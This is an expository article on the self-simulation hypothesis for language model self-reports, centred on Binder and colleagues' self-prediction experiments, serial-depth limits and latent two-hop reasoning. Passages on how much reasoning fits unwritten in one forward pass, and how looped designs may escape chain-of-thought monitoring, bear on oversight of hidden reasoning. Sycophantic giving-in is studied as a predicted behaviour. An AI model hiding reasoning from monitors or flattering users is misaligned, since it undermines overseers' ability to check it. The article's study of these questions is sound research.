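# Self-simulation as an explanation of accurate language model self-reports

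## What the self-simulation hypothesis says

Self-simulation is a proposed explanation of how a large language model can correctly describe an answer it has not yet given. Suppose a user asks a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and the model answers "u". In a separate conversation, the user gives the model only the unfinished sentence, and the model continues it with "Fuji", so its description was correct. According to the self-simulation hypothesis, the model was correct because it internally worked out "Fuji" while processing the user's question and then picked out the second letter.

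*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate self-simulation, which it offers as a speculative explanation of its own results. Binder and colleagues did not trace the word through a real network. The bare sentence, put to the model directly, is the *object-level question*, and "Fuji" is the *object-level behavior*. The user's roundabout version is a *hypothetical question*, and the feature it asks for, here the second character, is the *property*. Binder and colleagues ask for a property because a model could answer "what would your output be?" by ignoring the words around the quoted sentence and completing it as usual. Their other properties include whether a number would be even or odd and whether the chosen option would be the more wealth-seeking one.

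The model must also answer immediately, without first writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought). Otherwise it could write "Fuji", read the word back and spell it, and its success would need little explanation.

### How much fits into one forward pass

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, chunks of text that are often whole common words and sometimes parts of words. The network holds a list of numbers, called a state, for each input token, and a fixed stack of layers revises these states one layer after another. After the top layer, the last token's state gives the probabilities for the next token. One such run, from input to next token, is a *forward pass*. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, and finetuning adjusts them through further training on chosen examples. Binder and colleagues finetuned their models on hypothetical questions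 with the correct properties as answers. This training strengthens whatever route leads to "u", so it does not show which route the network takes.

Since "u" is the first thing the model writes, everything that produced it happened within one forward pass. In Binder and colleagues' diagram, the question enters at layer 1, "Fuji" is present at some layer n, and "u" appears k layers higher. In those k layers, the network must draw on what it learned about spelling, because it handles "Fuji" as a unit rather than as separate letters. It also cannot start on the spelling until it has settled on the word.

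The *serial depth* of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another in this way. A network can do many operations in parallel within a layer, but dependent steps need successive layers, so n + k cannot exceed the number of layers, L. A model that settles on "Fuji" only in its last few layers could complete the sentence and still fail the hypothetical question, because no layers would remain for working out the letter.

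A longer input does not add depth, meaning layers computed in sequence, even though each token brings its own column of states. When a layer updates a token's state, it can use the states of earlier tokens only as the previous layer left them. Suppose a network has 40 layers. The quoted sentence comes before the words about the second character, so the network can start on the completion at the token "Mount". If "Fuji" forms there at layer 25, the last token of the question can use it from layer 26 onwards, which leaves 15 layers for the spelling. The total is 40 layers however long the question is.

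*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this picture as the longest chain of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, that a system can run without passing through something readable, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design of language models, such a chain can go up through the layers or across to later tokens, but never back down. Longer text allows a slightly longer chain, because a layer has to add up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum input the bound is 4,490, of which the length of the text accounts for 120.

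Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers in general:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each token's state, S the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The depth is proportional to L. With d = 4000, each layer adds 65 steps for a one-token input and 95 for a billion-token input.

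Extra tokens that enter a model together add width to its computation. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) explains that m such tokens add parallel operations, while m tokens generated one after another add on the order of m × L sequential operations, where L is the number of layers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) makes the same point about meaningless filler, such as a row of dots between question and answer, which can greatly enlarge the computation but leaves its depth constant. To go deeper, an ordinary transformer has to generate a token and take it back in as input, a fact that the proofs in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also rely on. Once the model has written "Fuji", for example, the word re-enters at the first layer, and the next pass can use all L layers to work out the spelling.

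Some newer designs loosen the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. A latent-reasoning model feeds internal states back into itself without turning them into text. Sheffield and colleagues mention press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, may be a looped model. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, this kind of looping passes no more information between tokens than an ordinary transformer does. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a possible exception. If later tokens can read states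 from deeper loops of earlier ones, a limit on loops per token may not bound the depth of a whole text. For looped models, L in the argument above must therefore count every run of a layer, and outsiders may not know that number.

### The formal statement

Let x be the object-level question, M(x) the model's answer to it, and g the property, so that g("Fuji") = "u". Let q(x, g) be the hypothetical question that wraps x and asks for g. The self-report is accurate when

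M(q(x, g)) = g(M(x))

This equation concerns only accuracy, so it holds under any explanation of accurate self-reports. The self-simulation hypothesis adds that the network produces the report by computing M(x) inside the forward pass, with the same machinery that would have produced the answer, and then applying g to the result. Applying g is called the *read-off step*.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) give a formal counterpart of the equation in *Me, Myself, and π*. They describe a model by its policy π, the probability it gives to each possible next word after a text s, and call the model f-introspective if it can directly and accurately compute some function f of that policy. Their definition doesn't specify how the model computes f, but it shows that M(x) may be a distribution over possible answers instead of a single word. For example, a model might complete the mountain sentence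 with "Everest" 40 percent of the time, "Fuji" 35 percent and "Rushmore" 25 percent. If it simulated only its most likely answer, it would report "v" as the second letter. If it simulated the whole distribution, it would report "u", because "Fuji" and "Rushmore" together make up 60 percent. Binder and colleagues suspect that their models may simulate the whole distribution.

A report can be wrong even if the network simulates faithfully. The network never receives x alone, because the words "suppose you were asked" come with it, and those words can change the answer that forms, for example from "Fuji" to "Everest". A report can also be correct without any simulation. Training might have linked the phrase about summits directly to the letter "u", so that the network computes g(M(x)) as one function and "Fuji" never forms. A correct "u" is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, and better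 evidence has to come from the middle layers or from the point at which reports break down as the task gets deeper.

Other authors use the word differently. Naphade and colleagues forbid written reasoning so that a model cannot "self-simulate", by which they mean writing the answer out first. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model calls a copy of itself through its API and reads the response. Both procedures produce M(x) as readable text. Below, self-simulation always means the silent kind.

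### Three other ways to arrive at "u"

A network might instead hold a *stored self-description*, a general fact about its own tendencies. For the mountain sentence, the weights would have to contain something like "I name Fuji when a sentence calls for a mountain", which the network would look up without working through the sentence. It would be strange for a model to store such a specific fact, and it would need a great many of them to cover arbitrary sentences. Stored descriptions suit broad facts much better, such as "I prefer the safe option". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own workings.

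The monitoring account requires the network to contain both an internal state, such as an inclination towards "Fuji", and a *second-order representation*, which represents this inclination as something going on in the model. The report would draw on this second-order representation. Lindsey requires that the report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, that this influence run inside the network and not through text the model has already written, and that the model register the state as its own before or while reporting it. If an experimenter stimulates neurons that favor the word "love", and the model then completes "I am thinking about" with "love", Lindsey would not count that as meeting these conditions, because the stimulation produced the word without the model registering the state as its own. Self-simulation does not need second-order representations. "Fuji"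 serves as input to a spelling step, and nothing in the network has to mark it as a state of the model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore class the process as a first-order computation and do not call it introspection.

Both a stored self-description and a monitored state would give the model *direct access* to the reported fact, because the network would read the fact from a representation of it instead of recomputing the behavior.

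*Outside inference* uses no private information. The network would combine general knowledge of mountains, sentences and AI systems to guess what a model would write, and any other model could make the same guess. For the sentence about summits, the guess might well be "Everest", whose second letter is "v". In a clearer example from Binder and colleagues, the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, and a model can predict this about its own answer by doing the arithmetic. A model has *privileged access* when it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs cannot. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore expect a model with such access to judge its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output.

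The accounts predict different reports when the model's behavior changes. Suppose further finetuning makes the model write "Everest" where it used to write "Fuji", and none of the new examples contains a hypothetical question. A network that simulates its answer should change its report of the second letter from "u" to "v" without further training. A network that relies on a stored description should keep reporting "u" until something updates the description, and there is no particular reason for an outside guess to change. The accounts also differ in how much computation a harder question requires. Looking up a stored fact takes about the same number of layers whether x is easy or difficult, whereas simulation requires computing all of M(x) and then applying g.

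### What a simulated report leaves out

A report that comes from simulation has an advantage over a stored description because it cannot go out of date. Developers can also train a model to describe itself in a flattering way, and such a stored description would be false from the start. But Binder and colleagues concede that, for their tasks, a user could just ask the model the object-level question and see the answer. Self-reports appeal to them for the prospect of asking a model about its beliefs and goals, where there is no single answer to look at.

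The formal statement of the hypothesis gives little reason to expect that self-simulation explains accurate reports about a model's reasons, because the property g takes only the model's answer as input. If a model correctly predicts that it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, the choice may have come from training that favored profit, from the order of the options, or from a stray phrase in the prompt, and the prediction would be the same in each case. Naphade and colleagues' definitions separate functions of a model's policy from functions that also take its parameters (the weights) as input, and a report about reasons generally needs the parameters.

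Self-simulation faces a different difficulty with *dispositions*, which are tendencies that show over many situations, such as how often a model gives in when a user pushes back. One simulation yields an answer to one prompt. To report a rate by simulation, the network would have to run many imagined conversations in parallel and average the results, all within the same limited number of layers. Otherwise it would need a stored description or a guess.

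A network can't simulate long behavior in one forward pass. If M(x) is a short story of a thousand tokens, the model normally takes a thousand forward passes to write it, and each pass can build on the tokens already written. If a user asks for the main character's name in advance, the network has only one pass to answer. It might still get the name right if it tends to settle on a name before a plot, but not by simulating the story.

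## Predicting the second character of one's own answer

Binder and colleagues proposed self-simulation to explain why a language model, after some training, predicted its own short answers better than a different model did, even when the other model was stronger and had learned from the same kind of examples. They released the study as a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. All of their evidence is behavioral, based on comparing what a model wrote in one conversation with what it wrote in another.

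### Training a model on its own answers

To make a training example, the researchers asked the model an object-level question, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model answered "Togo". They then finetuned the model to answer "o" to a hypothetical question that quotes the country question and asks what the second character of its response would be. They collected the object-level answers at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word.

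Besides the second character, the properties included the first and third characters, the first three words, whether the answer starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, and whether the chosen option is in a named set, such as "either B or D". For questions with a moral side, the researchers asked whether the model had picked an option with a particular trait, such as the more wealth-seeking one.

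Training used about 30,000 examples from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colors, dilemmas about wealth, dilemmas about power, and science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The researchers tested on six other datasets: story sentences, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, dilemmas about short-term gain, dilemmas about survival, and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The properties were the same in training and testing. A model might practice giving the second character on Wikipedia sentences and then have to give the second character of an animal. It could not succeed by remembering its training answers, but it had practiced the read-off step many times. In both training and testing, it had to reply without written reasoning.

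Some properties are easy to guess. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time, it can score 80 percent by answering "even" to every question. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with a baseline, the score from always guessing the most common answer for that model, dataset and property. They count a score that doesn't beat this baseline as a failure.

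Before training, the models scored roughly at the baseline, with 32.6 percent for GPT-4o, 26.4 for Llama and 16.3 for GPT-3.5. After training, the scores on the new datasets were 49.4 percent for GPT-4o, 48.5 for Llama and 37.3 for GPT-3.5. Some of this rise is only better compliance, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. For instance, a model might reply that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. The trained models rarely refused, so this problem does not affect comparisons between them.

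The average of 49.4 percent combines very different questions, so it is less comparable to a coin flip than it looks. The trained GPT-4o was right 92.3 percent of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether its choice would be among the named options. It was right about the second character of its answer 49.8 percent of the time, up from 19.0 percent. Its accuracy on the third word rose only from 7.4 to 8.8 percent and did not beat the baseline.

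The trained Llama's accuracy at predicting its own answer fell from 67.3 percent for the first word to 12.2 percent for the second and 6.1 percent for the third. Accuracy fell more slowly for characters, from 63.7 percent for the first to 47.7 percent for the second and 30.0 percent for the third. Binder and colleagues attribute this decline to the difficulty of simulating later parts of an answer. To predict the second word, a network must do the work of two forward passes in one. Predicting the third character of the first word only requires spelling out more of that word. The decline is what we would expect from self-simulation, but it is weak evidence for it, because an outside guesser would also do worse on later words, each of which depends on the words before it.

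In the same figures, Llama predicted the first word of its answer correctly slightly more often than the first character (67.3 against 63.7 percent), and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 also did better on the word. This is harder to explain as outside guessing, because anyone who knows the word also knows its first letter, so a guesser should find the letter easier. The order makes sense if the network arrives at the word and then loses some accuracy in spelling it. The comparison is loose, since the two properties may not cover the same prompts. GPT-4 also shows the opposite order, with 41.6 percent for the word and 62.1 percent for the character.

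### The cross-prediction control

A model could reach 48.5 percent accuracy without any special knowledge of itself by learning from thousands of examples what sort of answer it tends to give. Any other model could learn the same thing from those examples, so Binder and colleagues tested the explanation by training a second model to predict the first.

Suppose Llama is the model to predict. The researchers trained Llama on its own behavior, which slightly changed how it answers ordinary questions. They then trained GPT-4o on examples made from the changed Llama's answers, matching the number and mix of Llama's own training examples. This gave GPT-4o a slight advantage, because it learned from the behavior used in the test, while Llama had learned from its behavior before the change. In the notation of the formal statement, M₁ is the trained Llama and M₂ is the GPT-4o trained to predict it.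 Both models receive the question q(x, g), and the correct answer for both is g(M₁(x)).

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and a Llama trained on GPT-4o's answers predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. If GPT-4o were simply better at this kind of question, it would have been more accurate in both comparisons. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did.

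GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself, and none on the datasets it had trained on. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to do two reasoning steps in one pass. This explanation fits self-simulation, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

The researchers checked several less interesting explanations for the gap. One was that Llama knew more about itself than GPT-4o did before any training, for example from text about Llama models. But the untrained models were poor at predicting themselves, and only GPT-4o scored slightly above the baseline. Another was that GPT-4o needed more examples to learn about another model. The researchers gave it between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior, and its accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000, where it was 35.2 percent. That is higher than the 31.8 percent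 in the main comparison but still more than 13 points below Llama's 48.5 percent.

The questions might also have handicapped the second model by asking for "the second character of *your* response" when the correct answer comes from a different model. For the conference version, Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" when training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9 to 35.7 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for GPT-4 predicting itself.

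A chart in the appendix suggests that the second model had learned to predict itself instead. The chart shows how often each model's predictions match the behavior of every model in the study, including those trained to predict another model. The GPT-4o trained on thousands of examples of Llama's behavior matched Llama 32 percent of the time and itself 42 percent of the time. No other model in the chart matched this GPT-4o's behavior more than 35 percent of the time, so its answers were not just easy to predict. The Llama trained in the same way to predict GPT-4o matched GPT-4o 37 percent of the time and itself 45 percent of the time.

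This pattern is good evidence for self-simulation. If a network answers "what would the second character be?" by forming its own answer and spelling it, then training it on examples from another model will mostly improve the spelling. The network will still spell its own answers, so it will be right about the other model only where the two agree. The stored-description account does not explain why training on examples about Llama would improve GPT-4o's predictions about itself.

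But the same pattern makes the control a weaker test of outside inference. The control needs a second model that makes the best possible use of the evidence about the first. A GPT-4o that keeps giving its own answers makes poor use of it, and a system that searches the examples for regularities instead of answering the questions itself might do better. Binder and colleagues also assume that examples of a model's behavior are roughly as useful to an observer as the model's whole training data. Lindsey reports the objection that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, which would make the advantage in self-prediction the extreme case of a general effect.

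Finetuning may only have taught the network to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". The question then becomes "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?", and the network works out a country and spells it. Llama would be right about itself whenever it names the same country under both wordings, and GPT-4o would be wrong about Llama whenever its own answer would be a different country. A skeptic could conclude that the model learned nothing about itself, but this is a disagreement with Binder and colleagues about what to call the process. The mechanism is the same as self-simulation, in which the network forms M(x) and applies g to it.

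### Predicting how often each answer comes up

The training examples came from answers at temperature 0, so each gives one correct letter but not its probability. Binder and colleagues asked whether the trained models still reproduce the probabilities. In their example, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If its predictions match its behavior, it should give "a" as the second character 70 percent of the time (for "cat" and "bat") and "e" 30 percent.

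For each of 1,000 new prompts, the researchers drew 20 answers to the object-level question and 20 to the hypothetical question at temperature 1, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities. They grouped the properties by how often they occurred in the object-level answers, compared the average frequency in each group with the average frequency the model predicted, and averaged the differences. This *mean absolute deviation* is 0 when the predictions match perfectly. For Llama and the second character of animal names, it was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after Llama trained on itself. When GPT-4o made the predictions about Llama, it was 21.3.

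This result is why Binder and colleagues suspect that the network simulates a whole distribution of answers. The network's computation for a given prompt is the same each time, and only the random draw at the end differs, so a single forward pass must already produce the 70 to 30 split between "a" and "e". If the network had simulated only its most likely answer, "cat", it would have put nearly all the probability on "a". To get the 70 to 30 split, it has to keep "cat", "bear" and "bat" with their weights, find the second letter of each, and add up the weights of those that share a letter. It can find the letters in parallel, so three animals need hardly more layers than one.

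Hedging is a less demanding explanation. When two answers are almost equally likely, it is hard to predict which one the model will give at temperature 0, so training rewards a predictor for dividing its probability between the two letters. A network could learn to do this without representing each alternative answer. But GPT-4o had the same incentive when it trained on Llama's answers, and it did barely better than the untrained Llama. If Llama was hedging, it was much better than GPT-4o at hedging in the right cases.

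The improvement also depends on the property. The table gives the mean absolute deviation for both models, with lower numbers for better predictions.

| Property | GPT-4o, untrained | GPT-4o, predicted by Llama | GPT-4o, trained on itself | Llama, untrained | Llama, predicted by GPT-4o | Llama, trained on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
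| Second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Among named options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

GPT-4o improved on every property. Llama improved a lot on words and characters, hardly at all on named options, and not at all on ethical stance, where GPT-4o predicted Llama's frequencies better than Llama did. The evidence for a simulated distribution is therefore strongest when the model has to read off the letters or words of its answer.

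Binder and colleagues also report that the trained models are well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers too, which never appeared in the training examples. For the second character, GPT-4o's deviation was 22.1 for the most likely answer, 4.5 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The comparison favors the lower ranks, because a second-ranked answer can't have a probability above 50 percent and a third-ranked one can't exceed a third, which leaves less room for large errors.

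Some prompts could show more directly whether a network simulates one answer or the whole distribution of answers. In the earlier example with "Everest", "Fuji" and "Rushmore", the second character of the most likely answer is "v", but the most likely second character across the whole distribution is "u". The training label would be "v", because it comes from the answer at temperature 0. A network that simulated the distribution would tend to output "u" and be marked wrong. The study does not report results for such prompts separately.

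### Changing the behavior and asking again

If GPT-4o predicts its answers from a stored self-description, that description should go out of date when its behavior changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it further on 1,000 ordinary questions, none of them hypothetical, with answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question asked for the next country after India, Thailand and Brazil, and Claude's answer was Korea. When given a new question, about the next country after France, Japan and Portugal, GPT-4o named Somalia before the additional training and China after it. The aim was to change GPT-4o's answers, which did not need to match Claude's.

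The researchers then repeated the hypothetical questions on new prompts for which GPT-4o's answer had changed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. Further finetuning can also make a model's answers less varied and so easier to predict. When the researchers rebalanced the test to correct for this, the figures were 36.3 and 21.3 percent.

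The gap was clearest for yes-or-no properties. On questions about ethical stance, GPT-4o's answers fit its new behavior 76.0 percent of the time. Since the test included only prompts on which the behavior had changed, the remaining 24.0 percent fit the old behavior. On questions about the second character, its answers fit the new behavior 33.8 percent of the time and the old behavior 23.7 percent.

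GPT-4 moved further than GPT-4o, matching its new behavior 33.6 percent of the time and its old behavior 12.2 percent, and it reached 92.4 percent for the new behavior on ethical stance. Llama did less well, matching its new behavior 30.4 percent of the time on average and its old behavior 19.5 percent. On named options it kept to the old behavior in 69.6 percent of cases, and on the third character the old behavior was also slightly ahead. The researchers call the results for GPT-3.5 weak. The conference paper's chart for that model doesn't show how weak they are, because its bars repeat the numbers from another chart, on accuracy before and after self-prediction training. Two of the bars add up to more than 100 percent on a yes-or-no property, which is impossible in this test.

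These results fit self-simulation and count against a stored self-description, which should have kept giving the old answers. They also count against the model having learned a fixed link from a question's wording to a letter. Llama's predictions about named options are an exception, as would be expected if Llama had learned such a link for that property.

When models were finetuned on more than 1,000 examples of new behavior, they began to lose the ability to predict themselves, although early trials suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples reduces this loss. Self-simulation is consistent with this loss if the read-off step is a skill that finetuning installed and further finetuning can overwrite. But the simulated answer and the report are less tightly connected than the diagram with "Fuji" suggests, because a model's ordinary answers can change while the step from answer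 to report stops working.

This evidence counts less against outside inference than against a stored description. Although there is no obvious reason for a general guess about what an AI system would say to follow GPT-4o's new behavior, the additional training changed the weights GPT-4o would use to make that guess. If GPT-4o learned from Claude's answers that a different country is the natural continuation of a list, its guess about any system would shift in the same direction. Binder and colleagues argue that another model with the same additional training would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, but they did not train a second model to check this.

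### Predicting whether it will give in

In the preprint, Binder and colleagues also tested properties that do not depend on the letters in the answer. They showed a model a multiple-choice question with its own answer and asked whether it would change that answer if the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A tendency to give in to such pushback is a form of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. As in the main experiment, they trained Llama on its own record of giving in and GPT-4o on Llama's record.

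Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time when predicting whether it would give in, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. The researchers also found no advantage for self-prediction when they asked whether a user's stated opinion had influenced an answer, such as when the user said that a Stanford professor favored option B.

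Both models evidently learned something about when Llama gives in, and an outsider could learn it too. Llama may give in more often on hard questions or on certain subjects, for example, and any model that learned from its record could pick up such a rule. Outside inference is therefore enough to explain Llama's accurate self-reports in this case, though the result doesn't prove that Llama used it. Llama might have simulated its reply to the pushback and compared it with its first answer while GPT-4o relied on a general rule, and both might have ended up at about 75 percent. But because an outsider can match Llama's self-reports, their accuracy gives no reason to believe that Llama simulated itself.

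The result also shows that accuracy and privileged access don't always go together. Llama's reports about its sycophancy were 74.5 percent accurate, far more accurate than its reports about the second character of its answers, but only the second-character reports gave evidence of privileged access. A user could get an equally accurate prediction of how Llama will respond to pushback by asking GPT-4o.

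Later studies of explanations and behavior rates mostly agree with this negative result. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model predicted its own behavior rates less accurately than an outside model did when both had the same record of its past behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did.

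The training on letters and words did not give the models broader self-knowledge either. For the conference version, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict simple properties of its answers and asked it to detect bias in its answers and judge whether they were correct. It did about as well as GPT-4o without that training, and all the scores were between 47 and 55 percent. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, its overall score rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. The exception was one task that closely resembles self-prediction, where its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. If the training had improved a general description of GPT-4o in its weights, scores on some of the other tests should have risen too. A gain on one similar task is more consistent with practice at a particular procedure, such as forming an answer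 and reading a property off it.

Binder and colleagues also mention failures to predict properties of long answers, such as a movie review, and point out that self-simulation would explain these failures.

### From preprint to conference paper

The conference version keeps the title, the main experiments and the conclusion that models can learn about themselves by introspection, but it claims less elsewhere. The preprint's abstract describes introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states, and suggests that a model might one day report on its feelings or desires, which could help settle whether its interests matter morally. The conference abstract omits feelings and desires and refers to "a specific capability", accessing facts about oneself, in "certain domains". The conference version also moves the discussion of moral status from the main text to the appendix.

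The authors also became more careful about what the control can prove. The preprint makes the failure of a stronger second model part of the definition of introspection. The conference version uses it as a test for introspection, and the authors concede in a footnote that such a failure doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the training data. They also wrote in the preprint that they "consider and exclude" other explanations, but kept only "consider" in the conference version.

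The conference version omits the comparison of 74.5 and 76.5 percent for sycophancy, so its readers will not learn that self-prediction can succeed without any advantage over cross-prediction. It describes models as currently unable to detect biases such as sycophancy in their own answers. That fits the GPT-4o trained only on simple properties, but in the preprint, Llama predicted its own sycophancy well after training on its own record, and another model did equally well.

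Both versions present self-simulation tentatively. The preprint calls it a "potential mechanism", and the conference paper introduces it with "we speculate". In both, the authors write that their main concern is whether models have access to facts about themselves, and that the mechanism is a separate matter. The preprint also extends the idea to confidence. To report how likely it is to answer a factual question correctly, a model might form its possible answers, detect that one has a probability of 80 percent, and turn that number into the words "I'm 80% confident". The read-off step would then use the answer's probability instead of its spelling. The conference version drops this suggestion.

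Every percentage in the study is a rate of agreement between predictions and answers, and several mechanisms could produce the same rates. A network that learned to compute g(M(x)) directly, without first forming "Fuji", might also predict itself better than other models do, and its predicted letters might change when its answers change. A network that monitors its own inclinations would also pass both tests, since its inclinations would change along with its behavior. To distinguish these mechanisms, researchers would have to examine the layers between the question and the letter. The preprint suggests doing this with models whose weights are public, such as Llama 70B.

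## Two reasoning steps without writing anything down

A network that reports "u" for the mountain sentence by self-simulation must select "Fuji" and then find its second letter, all in one forward pass. Researchers have mostly studied unwritten two-step computation with factual questions, which don't ask the model about itself. These studies show whether language models are capable of self-simulation, and researchers could also use their methods to detect it inside a network.

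### Questions with a hidden middle answer

Suppose a model must answer in one word when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To reach "Austin" by reasoning, it has to connect Dallas with Texas and then Texas with Austin, although Texas isn't mentioned in the question. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question and Texas the *bridge*, which is the role "Fuji" plays in self-simulation.

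A correct "Austin" is weak evidence that the network worked out Texas first, because Dallas and Austin appear together in a lot of text and training may have linked them directly. Researchers therefore look for the bridge, Texas, inside the network. One method, the *logit lens*, takes a state from a middle layer and converts it into word probabilities in the way the network normally does only after the top layer. If "Texas" scores highly at layer 20 and "Austin" only at layer 30, the network seems to have taken the two steps in order. But the network might represent Texas only because the question mentions Dallas, and reach "Austin" by another route.

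A stronger test is to swap the bridge, using a method called *activation patching*. *Position* (2026) illustrates the method with the prompt "Paris is the capital of", which a model continues with "France". The researcher runs the model on "Rome is the capital of", records one token's state at one layer, and copies it into the same place in the Paris run. If the output changes to "Italy", that state carried information that the answer depends on. For Dallas, the researcher could copy in a state from a sentence about Oakland and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". The Oakland sentence should not prompt the model for a capital, because the copied state might then already contain "Sacramento", and the change would not be evidence of a second step.

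*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looked for bridges in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The prompts listed pairs of items linked by an unstated bridge, and the model had to complete a new pair. For example, a landmark might be paired with the capital of its country, with the country as the bridge. The model reached high accuracy with 20 example pairs, and internal evidence suggested that it first formed a representation of the bridge.

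Networks don't always take the steps in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that successive steps happen in successive layers, and describes cases where a model recalls the knowledge for a later step directly. A self-predicting network might likewise arrive at "u" without first computing "Fuji".

### Which pairs of facts models can combine

In 2024, it was still unclear whether models could combine facts without writing out their reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorized shortcuts by finetuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

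Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used real facts but excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the bridge is a year. The best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year. A model's success on one kind of two-step question is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

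*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models reliably answer new two-hop questions when the second hop stays within what they saw in training, and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. The likely reason is that the model needs the second fact later in the network. When "Texas" is in the prompt, the model can look up the capital from the first layers onwards. In the Dallas question, "Texas" only forms partway through the network, and later layers may not hold the fact in a usable form. The paper proposes looping the layers, which would let the model run them again after the intermediate answer has formed.

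The read-off step faces the same difficulty. A network mostly learns to spell "Fuji" from text in which the word is part of the input. In self-simulation, it has to spell a word that formed at, say, layer 25. Binder and colleagues' finetuning gave their models thousands of examples of doing this. That may be why the models scored roughly at the baseline before finetuning and well above it afterwards, although nobody has tested this explanation.

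Ordinary training does little to build this skill in small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put birth years in the prompt and asked for one that the model could find only by first following a link. Guessing would give 33.3 percent accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, but most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Nearly all the other models scored close to the guessing rate.

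### How far recent models get

Large commercial models do much better. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. It measured how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. This time was just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly every year for six years. Gould and colleagues projected that it could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. The measure doesn't count reasoning steps, and a task that takes a person three minutes may need few steps that depend on one another.

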